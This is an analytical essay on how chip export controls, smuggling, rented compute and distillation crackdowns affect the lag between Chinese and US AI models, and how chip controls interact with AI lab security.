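If invention, copying and distillation have made up for missing chips, Chinese models should trail US ones by less than we would expect from the difference in compute. Researchers have only rough estimates of both the lag and the difference in compute. Until late 2026, Chinese labs could usually find another source for the chips they lost, so it is hard to tell how scarcity affected them. New restrictions that autumn cut off several of these sources at about the same time, so the models Chinese labs release in 2027 should provide a better test.

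### How far Chinese models trail

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI uses it to measure the capability lag, the time a Chinese model takes to match a US one. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14.

The lag is hard to measure to within a month or two. The best US score rose by about one point a month, from 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Alibaba's best reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3, with a margin of error of about three points either way, or about three months of US progress at that pace.

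Other measures give different answers. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage difference means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. Many of the comparisons involve easy questions that both models answer well. Heffernan reports that on a harder test, a joint US–UK assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest US models in cyber tasks.

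Estimates from late 2026 are close to Epoch AI's average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. For models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, Epoch AI reports an average lag of only four months since January 2026, but a score difference of eight points, which the best US score took about eight months to gain in 2025. The same score difference means a shorter lag when the leaders improve faster.

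### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Compute spending covers all of a lab's work, but MiniMax and Zhipu are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, and a dollar buys less compute for a company that has to pay extra for restricted chips.

Analysts also count chips. To add up different types of chip, they convert each one to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, was nearly the same.

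The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, so the rest of the world had about six times as much compute as China, and the US advantage can't have been larger than that. Yet 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the US advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 times. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* attributes the same figure to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, but describes it as an advantage in training compute. US purchases during 2026 and a narrower definition of compute could help explain the difference. How much efficiency Chinese labs must have gained depends heavily on which figure is right.

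Comparing individual models avoids the problem of counting chips. The scores and training compute below come from Epoch AI, which marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139.3 |
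| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.1 |

R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute, though Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size. Comparing Qwen3 with gpt-oss-120b is fairer because the two took almost the same compute to train. Qwen3 scored nearly six points higher. That result makes it hard to argue that Alibaba was years behind OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Alibaba had better methods, because gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model.

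The table can't separate invention from distillation, because it leaves out the compute behind any stronger model whose answers a lab used for training.

### Where China's chips come from

ChinaTalk's April count divides the supply into four sources. The percentages below are calculated from its central estimates.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
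| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

By the autumn of 2026, the Institute for Progress put China's total AI compute at 4.6 million H100 equivalents. Remote access supplied nearly a quarter of it and smuggled chips another fifth, according to an analysis in the Hindustan Times. On these figures, more than two-fifths of the total came from remote access, which the export controls had left open, and smuggling, which they were meant to stop.

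The share for rented chips is especially uncertain because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e and thinks the lower end is more likely. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies have available to rent. ChinaTalk reduced its estimate of the rented share from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November after building a new model of China's supply.

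Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and adjusts for allegations that may be false, chips that may never have reached China, and undetected cases. The second is based on how many dealers sell restricted chips inside China and how many each sells. Epoch AI puts the smuggled chips at about a third of China's compute, a larger share than the Institute for Progress gives, partly because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips.

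Customs records offer some independent evidence of chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

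We can learn little from the lag about earlier rounds of controls because Chinese companies kept getting chips through these routes. After the October 2022 rules, they bought about 116,000 H800s in a year, and after the US banned those, they bought about 1.5 million of the much weaker H20. When the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, smuggling increased. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s that year, three times as much as in 2024. Chinese companies also rented more chips. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That deal was about 45 times the size at which a deal now requires a licence.

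The controls changed the price, quality and reliability of the chips that labs could get. But the total supply never clearly fell between 2022 and 2025, so those years can't show how labs would respond if it did.

### What a steady lag can show

Suppose US and Chinese labs have equally good methods at any given time, and effective compute grows by the same factor *g* each year in both countries. If the US labs have *R* times as much compute, the Chinese labs reach a given level after

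lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

The lag stays the same as long as *R* does, so a steady lag doesn't imply that Chinese labs have become unusually efficient. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap hasn't changed much because the overall compute gap hasn't either, though the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold US advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but it observed a lead of only about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. In the formula, a 13-month lag with a 16-fold gap implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 6.5-month lag corresponds to only a fourfold gap, so something would have to make Chinese labs' compute four times as effective.

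Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation saves severalfold in compute, which is consistent with a factor of four. However, that factor is a remainder calculated from uncertain inputs. If the compute gap is six-fold, the expected lag is only about eight and a half months, and the factor left to explain is 1.5. Faster progress would also shrink the factor. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and training compute grows fourfold, a 16-fold gap would produce an expected lag of nine months and leave a factor of about two.

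Each of the main explanations can account for a factor of this size. The case for additional chips as an explanation has become stronger. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese labs carry the "fingerprint" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the labs could only have rented or smuggled. ChinaTalk also estimates that rented clusters supply about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because the rented clusters are much larger than clusters of domestic chips.

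Chinese labs' own inventions count towards the unexplained factor only where US labs lack equivalent methods, and DeepSeek's openness makes a lasting fourfold advantage unlikely. Stolen training methods could explain why Chinese methods are as good as the formula assumes, but not better. Distillation and uncounted chips are therefore the likelier explanations for any large unexplained factor, and both came under pressure in the autumn of 2026.

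### Two restrictions in one autumn

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others. It described its strengthened defences in October. OpenAI also reported disrupting attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The US rule on rented compute took effect on November 19.

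The first model reported to be affected was Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Zhipu had planned to release it in November but had not done so by November 26, according to two unnamed people cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

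The dates partly support that account of the causes. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the rule had barely had time to interrupt a training run due to finish in November. Ordinary engineering trouble could also have delayed the model, since labs often miss release dates even without US restrictions.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. An unnamed person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it lost all overseas access. Kimi K4 might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has not confirmed this worst-case forecast. The company had also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and begun looking for compute in Europe.

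Martin Lau, president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would be late. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said the company's compute shortage could become more severe over the next two years. These public statements deserve more weight than the anonymous reports because listed companies can get into trouble for misleading investors. However, executives may still prefer to warn of delays early, and it is easier for them to blame US export controls than their own engineers.

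Some of the compute shortage predated the rule. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, unnamed engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 in July. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the documents users could give its chatbot, and unnamed people said it was moving compute to training.

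China's government also contributes to the shortage. The US now allows exporters to sell the H200 under licence, but China has effectively blocked imports of it to make companies use domestic chips. Officials have made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The value of extra compute to a smaller lab therefore depends on Chinese as well as US policy, and both would be partly responsible for any inventions that follow.

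### How much the rule could change the lag

The title of ChinaTalk's November article puts the value of remote access at six months of US lead. The article describes this as a lead in compute, which can differ considerably from a lead in capability. It also makes the lead conditional on Commerce Department enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts.

The Institute for Progress expected China's supply to grow from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including an increase in rented chips from 1 million to 2.8 million. China rents 22% of its total compute and a third of the compute suited to the most advanced training. If we assume for simplicity that compute doubles in a year, losing the 22% would set China back by about four months, and losing the third would set it back by about seven. But if better methods also triple efficiency each year, effective compute grows sixfold, and the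 same losses delay a given capability by only about one and a half to three months.

A change that small would be hard to detect in a lag that has ranged from four to 14 months. The effect on individual labs could be much larger. On the same assumptions, a lab that lost three-quarters of its compute would fall back by more than nine months. The national average could therefore hide most of the rule's effect, especially if the best Chinese model comes from a company that has stockpiled plenty of chips.

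The calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate even when labs have less compute for experiments. The delay will grow over time if Anthropic is right that discovery depends heavily on compute, but it will shrink if scarcity makes labs invent more.

### The move to Huawei chips

Unnamed people cited in the Wall Street Journal report said DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Neither company had confirmed this. DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips before, at the urging of government officials, and failed. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that August that DeepSeek had postponed a model because it couldn't complete the training on Huawei hardware.

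Alibaba is making a similar change with chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Wu has said on the record that the company is training the next generation of Qwen on in-house chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. His statement leaves open how much of the training will use those chips.

Chinese engineers are making a substitute for Nvidia's technology more usable, much as British inventors adapted their machines to Indian cotton. DeepSeek, for example, is rewriting its code for CANN, Huawei's alternative to the Nvidia software that most labs use. A successful DeepSeek V5 would show that Chinese labs can train a leading model without Nvidia. To show greater algorithmic efficiency, DeepSeek would also have to disclose how much compute it used to train the model.

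Huawei can replace only part of what the labs could lose. It planned to make about 750,000 units of its latest chip in 2026. If each ran at about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, as Tom's Hardware reports for the forthcoming Ascend 950DT, a year's output would be equivalent to about 375,000 H100s. That is less than two-fifths of the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates China rents. Huawei's large cluster in Inner Mongolia has around 7% of the computing power of the largest US data centre.

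China's AI chip production is hard to expand. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, a type of fast memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of its HBM3 is usable. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress expected Huawei to make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more compute, because the share also rises when imports fall.

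Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. He says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. This difference helps test the two hypotheses about scarcity, because some labs will lose more compute than others at the same time.

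### What each hypothesis predicts for 2027

If chip scarcity leads mainly to invention, Chinese labs should fall behind for a while and then recover using less compute than before. If it mainly makes theft more valuable, they should try harder to take US labs' methods and model outputs, and their progress should depend on how well US labs protect those methods and outputs. If access to chips explained most of their earlier success, they should fall behind and stay behind until they find more hardware.

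| Observation | Scarcity drives invention | Scarcity raises the value of theft | Chips explained most of the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | Widens, then narrows while chips remain short | Narrows only where theft succeeds | Widens and stays wide until supply recovers |
| Published techniques | More methods that save compute, with tests that others can repeat | No clear increase, and some gains that the papers don't explain | Fewer, as labs cut experiments |
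| Theft attempts | No increase linked to the loss of chips | Increase most at labs that lost the most chips | Little change for methods, but more chip smuggling and hidden rentals |
| Release pace | Slows for one generation, then recovers | Recovers at labs that obtain US methods or outputs | Remains slow, especially for flagship models |

The lag alone can't distinguish invention from theft, since either could narrow it. A published technique is better evidence of invention. If a Chinese lab fully describes a new method and researchers elsewhere confirm that it saves compute, the lab has at least contributed something others can check. The evidence would be stronger if US labs then adopted the method. But a lab may keep a good invention secret to protect its advantage, so a lack of papers would not show that it had stopped inventing.

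Counts of theft attempts are difficult to interpret because US labs are looking harder for them. An unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to exploit. If so, stronger defences moved some of the copying elsewhere. This shift doesn't show that chip scarcity increased demand for copying, because Moonshot would have needed another model to distil from even with plenty of chips. A better test is whether theft attempts rise more among Chinese labs that lose rented compute than among those with large stocks of their own, particularly attempts to obtain training methods through hacking or insiders.

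The two restrictions should also affect different products. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that limits on distillation will be felt first, because they interfere with post-training for smaller updates, while limits on remote access will affect the long pretraining runs behind flagship models. If updates arrive late but flagships arrive on time, losing distillation probably did more harm. If only the flagships are late, that would suggest a shortage of compute.

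While GLM-5.5 was late, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model built on an existing one, and claimed that a new design lets it match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The design could be the kind of invention that scarcity encourages, or GLM-5.4 could be a cheaper model that Zhipu released to fill the gap. It would take independent tests and a figure for training compute to tell which. Parameter counts aren't enough, because a model with fewer parameters may have taken more training compute for its size.

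### What could mislead us

Stockpiles will delay the effect of the rule. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips, and a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, where Beijing could let them into the mainland. Smaller labs have fewer chips in reserve, but even their early 2027 releases will have had much of their training before the February deadline. Models that begin pretraining after that date will be a better test of the rule's effect, and few of them will appear before the second half of the year.

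A slower release pace may also have nothing to do with research. According to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money, so they have reason to release even minor improvements on schedule. A count of releases would not distinguish minor improvements from major ones, so each release needs a score and, where possible, an estimate of its compute.

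A change to a benchmark can make the US–China gap appear to widen when it hasn't. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but it also notes that the index had recently changed its method and that Chinese models do worse on some of the added tests, including one for invented answers. Comparing the November scores with those from the summer would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the index. Testing old and new models on the same set of questions avoids this problem.

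Epoch AI points out that the leading US labs can also run more of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but would probably grow within a few years. The US lead could then widen even if Chinese labs lost no chips and became much better at saving compute. Comparing Chinese labs with one another partly avoids this problem. If Moonshot falls behind DeepSeek after losing its rented chips, faster research at US labs can't easily explain the difference.

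## What the interaction implies for chip controls and lab security

The US government can restrict the chips that Chinese labs get, and US labs can protect their unpublished techniques. Each policy has other aims and drawbacks, including effects on chipmakers' sales and relations with Beijing, but this section covers only whether having one makes the other more or less valuable. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Lennart Heim and Chris Miller, raises one version of this question, whether espionage will make export controls obsolete.

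### A case with both policies

Suppose a US lab has 10 units of compute and a secret technique that triples its efficiency, which gives it 30 units of effective compute. A Chinese lab has 1 unit if the chip controls are tight and 3 if they are loose. If the technique leaks, the Chinese lab's effective compute triples as well. The US lead is then:

| | Secret kept | Technique leaks |
|---|---|---|
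| Tight controls | 30 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Loose controls | 10 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

In this simple case, tight controls triple the US lead whether or not the technique leaks, and keeping the technique secret triples it whichever controls are in force. Neither policy changes the other's value, so espionage does not make the controls obsolete.

The same is true when the lead is measured in time. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, a lead of 30 to 1 equals about 23 months, 10 to 1 about 15 months, and 3.3 to 1 about eight months, so each policy adds a little over seven months.

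Measuring a leak's effect by subtraction can mislead, because the leak multiplies the Chinese lab's effective compute by the same factor under tight and loose chip controls. It cuts the lead by 20 points under tight controls (from 30 to 10) but by fewer than 7 under loose ones, which makes security look more valuable when chips are scarce. Yet it also gives the Chinese lab 2 extra units of effective compute under tight controls and 6 under loose ones, which makes security look more valuable when chips are plentiful.

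The controls could still affect security by giving Chinese labs more reason to steal. Suppose they raise the chance of a leak from 20% to 40%. The US lab would then lose, on average, another fifth of the seven months it gains from secrecy, or about a month and a half, compared with the seven months gained from the controls. Security that kept the chance at 20% would prevent this loss, so to this extent tight controls make security more valuable.

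There is little evidence that chip controls push Chinese labs to steal methods. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, called the growing number of thefts a sign that China is increasingly desperate for restricted technology. But its example of theft from a US AI developer is Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's files before the chip controls existed. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect buyers who lose one source of compute to look for another, for instance by smuggling chips when cloud rental tightens. Chinese companies have made such switches before, and this is much better documented than labs turning to stolen methods.

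### What breaks the symmetry

Thresholds matter most when the aim is to prevent a particular capability. In the example, the Chinese lab has 1 unit of effective compute if both policies hold, 3 if one fails and 9 if both fail. If the capability requires 5 units, either policy alone is enough to prevent it. If it requires 2 units, the lab can reach it when just one policy fails, so both are needed.

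Suppose each policy has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other. With a threshold of 5 units, adding the second policy cuts the risk from 30% to 9%. With a threshold of 2 units, one policy alone leaves the risk at 100%, and both together reduce it to 51%.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one lab to match the leaders' training runs, not as much as the United States has, and that it could probably assemble that amount in the near term. CSIS expects this threshold to rise to millions of chips by 2030, more than China could put together from smuggled, weakened and domestic chips. It also expects China to respond by looking for algorithms that need far less compute, and a stolen technique would serve the same purpose.

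Which threshold applies, if any, depends on what the controls are for. Tang and Tran complain that the US government has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or shape the conditions in which it develops. If the goal is to slow growth, the calculation in months is the right one. If the goal is a cap, chip controls and lab security may be substitutes, or each may be useless without the other.

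Chip controls and lab security tend to reinforce each other because validating a technique takes compute. Suppose a Chinese lab uses half its compute for experiments and needs 0.75 unit-years of experiments to find and confirm a technique. This takes six months if the lab has 3 units of compute under loose controls, and 18 months if it has 1 unit under tight controls, so a secret lasts three times as long under tight controls. If US methods improve threefold a year and every advance is this hard to rediscover, perfect secrecy gives the US lab a lead in methods of about 1.7x under loose controls and 5.2x under tight ones.

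Those figures are upper limits because many techniques take little compute to find. A Chinese lab may be close to discovering these techniques despite the controls, and keeping them secret would then delay it by only weeks or months. Chip controls also lose their effect over time, but more slowly, because China needs years to build chip factories.

Scale dependence has the opposite effect. If the technique depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer did, a 3x gain for the US lab is worth about 1.9x to a lab with 3 units of compute and 1.2x to a lab with 1 unit.

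| | Secret kept | Scale-dependent technique leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Tight controls | 30 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Loose controls | 10 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |

Tight controls now multiply the lead by 3 if the technique stays secret and by about 4.6 if it leaks. Part of their value is that they limit the damage from theft, because a lab with few chips can't gain much from what it steals. For the same reason, security is worth less when controls are tight. The reverse would be true for a technique that helps small labs more than large ones, as data filtering may.

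### Whether chips or secrets give the larger lead

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner called protecting algorithmic secrets much more important than export controls. In terms of the two-by-two case, he expected a far larger factor for secrets than for chips.

So far the evidence is against Aschenbrenner's forecast. Estimates of the US advantage in compute range from about six-fold to 16-fold, yet Chinese labs have matched US models after seven months on average and have often found or learned the methods behind them. Aschenbrenner could reply that his forecast hasn't been fairly tested because US labs failed to secure their secrets, but Chinese labs' published work suggests that they would have found many of the methods anyway.

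Export controls explain only part of the compute gap, however. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spend about a quarter as much as US ones on AI chips. Together these estimates imply that US companies buy 6.4 times as much compute, with the controls accounting for a factor of 1.6 and the difference in spending for a factor of 4. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also lists scarce capital, along with export controls, as a reason Chinese labs are short of compute.

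An estimate based on price understates the effect of controls on labs that can't get more chips at any price, and the 2026 rule on rented compute should increase that effect. But if removing the controls would shrink the US lead by a factor of only 1.6, a single secret worth 2x in compute would matter more than the controls. Amodei's account of compute multipliers suggests that leading labs have some secrets that large and more that are worth about 1.2x. Four stolen techniques worth 1.2x each would together be worth 2.1x if their gains multiplied, but experiments suggest that such gains often don't.

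AI Futures Project nevertheless prioritizes chip controls, mainly because it doubts that labs can keep secrets. It describes every leading company as constantly taking ideas from the others by hiring their researchers, reading their papers or talking to their models. It also thinks enforcement is cheap. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $200 million when AI Futures Project wrote, and the group thought a few hundred million dollars more could decide the race. One proposal it cites asked for $57 million.

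This argument is about what a dollar achieves. Leaks of algorithmic secrets don't by themselves make chips more valuable. In the simple case, the controls triple the lead in both columns of the table. Leaks raise the value of controls only when the leaked technique depends on scale.

Aschenbrenner thinks secrets are easier to keep than that. He wrote that in 2024 thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but probably only dozens needed to know in detail how a given breakthrough worked. His example was quantitative trading firms, whose employees could reveal the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. The comparison gives some reason to think labs can protect implementation details and lists of what failed. It applies less well to the main idea behind a breakthrough, because a trading firm doesn't sell its strategy to the public, whereas an AI lab releases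 a product that shows what is possible. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with similar models within months, without any known theft.

A lab that steals the weights of a finished model skips the whole training run, so chip controls do nothing to delay it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could get around the controls this way. Lab security determines whether they get the model. They would still need chips to run it, so the controls would limit how much work it could do. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, and a Chinese lab with three times as much compute could run three times as many copies of it.

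### Whether adaptation defeats the controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a dependable chokepoint because smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce, labs increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and the race is now to deploy models quickly as well as to build the best one. It instead proposes combining limits on training compute, limits on who can query advanced models and how much, and checks on who uses them through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to evade all of these at once.

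The enforcement argument is strong because so much of China's supply has come from smuggled and rented chips. But this is a reason to enforce the controls better. Since November, the United States has had a rule on rented compute, which is a version of one of the layers Chatham House proposed.

The argument that Chinese labs can adapt to the controls is weaker. Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. But DeepSeek published most of its methods, and US labs can apply them to far more hardware. If both sides adopt an efficiency gain, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. The gain does help China reach a fixed level of capability sooner, so Chatham House's case is stronger against controls meant to cap China's capability than against controls meant to keep the US ahead. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls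 Backfire*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project also warns against treating algorithmic efficiency and raw compute as interchangeable.

Barnett concludes that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Even if he is right, they still leave Chinese labs with fewer chips on which to use the methods they find. The main loss would be to security, because tight controls wouldn't make secrets last longer, so protecting them would gain less time. His figures apply best to ideas that need the least compute to develop, because they leave out failed experiments and most large-scale checks. He thinks governments that want to slow algorithmic progress would need legal measures as well as limits on compute.

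Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that an advantage in compute grows into an advantage in algorithms. It wants the United States to both tighten chip controls and curb distillation, which it claims could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington closed the remaining routes. If both countries have equally good methods and effective compute grows sixfold a year, an elevenfold gap produces a lag of 16 months, which is within Anthropic's range, but with thirteenfold growth the lag is only 11 months.

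Distillation could cut that 16-month lead by about nine months if it makes Chinese compute four times as effective. On these numbers, Anthropic is right that chip controls alone might not produce the lead it wants.

Curbs on distillation take more away from a lab with fewer chips, because distillation can't get a lab much past the model it copies. In the earlier example, the US model took 100 units of compute, and a fourfold saving let a Chinese lab with 10 units do as well as if it had 40. A lab with 50 units can only get to about 100, a twofold gain. If distillation needs a minimum amount of compute, as Anthropic claims, the pattern would reverse for a lab with very few chips. Chip controls and curbs on distillation should therefore reinforce each other most when the chip shortage is moderate, which is roughly the situation the leading Chinese labs have been in.

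### What secrecy costs US research

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow US labs. He argues that the United States would still do better to move at 90% of full speed and keep its secrets than to move at full speed and have everything stolen immediately, because the theft would leave it with no lead in methods.

The benefit of secrecy depends on how fast Chinese labs would progress without the leaks. Suppose US methods improve threefold a year at full speed, and secrecy slows US labs to 90% of that speed. If Chinese labs can manage half of full speed by themselves, US labs gain 0.4 years of full-speed progress on them every year, equivalent to about 1.55 times as much compute. If Chinese labs can manage 90%, secrecy slows US research without widening the US lead.

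Partial security is a less attractive tradeoff. Suppose US advances now take six months to reach Chinese labs, and new measures extend this to nine months while slowing US research to 90% of full speed. The US lead in methods grows from six months of full-speed progress to about eight, but every year US labs fall another five weeks behind where they would have been. A government that cares only about the lead might accept this, but one that also wants the benefits of faster research might not.

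The measures also slow down the lab that adopts them. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because a lab that becomes 10% slower falls behind its US competitors, even though the country benefits if they all accept the same slowdown. He concludes that the government has to be involved, and that labs should begin early because a sudden crackdown later would disrupt them more. His full list of measures includes clusters cut off from the internet, security clearances, constant monitoring of staff, research in rooms built for classified work and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency.

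Such measures could drive researchers away. AI Futures Project expects that many would resign if the government moved them to a military base and took away their phones. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Researchers who leave take what they know with them, so overly harsh security can itself cause leaks.

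Secrecy also makes labs repeat each other's work. US labs learn from one another through the same gossip and hiring that benefit China. If a search takes 400 units of compute, as in the earlier example, three labs that share nothing would use 1,200 in total to find the same technique. This duplication hurts US labs less than it would Chinese ones, but it still uses up some of the compute advantage that the chip controls protect.

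The easiest measures to adopt avoid most of these drawbacks. A lab can restrict the results of its large experiments to the people who need them without moving anyone to a military base. A lab short of chips would find those results the hardest to reproduce.

### Export law and know-how

The government could try to protect techniques under the export law it uses to control chips. That law already covers some technical knowledge, though not labs' training methods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

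One episode shows what an extension might involve. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports suggest that officials acted after someone found a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners and, for the more specialised model, Anthropic's own foreign employees.

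Members of both parties in Congress questioned the legal basis for the restrictions, a legal technology company sued, and the department withdrew them at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order concerned access to finished models, but a similar order on training methods would affect work within research teams, where a lab might need a licence before a foreign colleague could read an experiment's results.

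Such a control would also miss the published papers from which Chinese labs have taken most of their methods, because the export regulations generally do not cover published information or basic research that scientists intend to publish. The government could control only what labs already keep secret. A licence requirement would mainly add to the penalties that trade secret law already imposes on insiders who pass on secrets.

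Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to encryption in the 1990s. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison works well for published techniques and downloadable models, but less well for unpublished ones, because many cryptographers wanted to publish and the leading AI labs now don't. Their other warning, that experts can carry knowledge to whichever country offers them the most, applies whether or not the work is published.

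### Treating model extraction as industrial espionage

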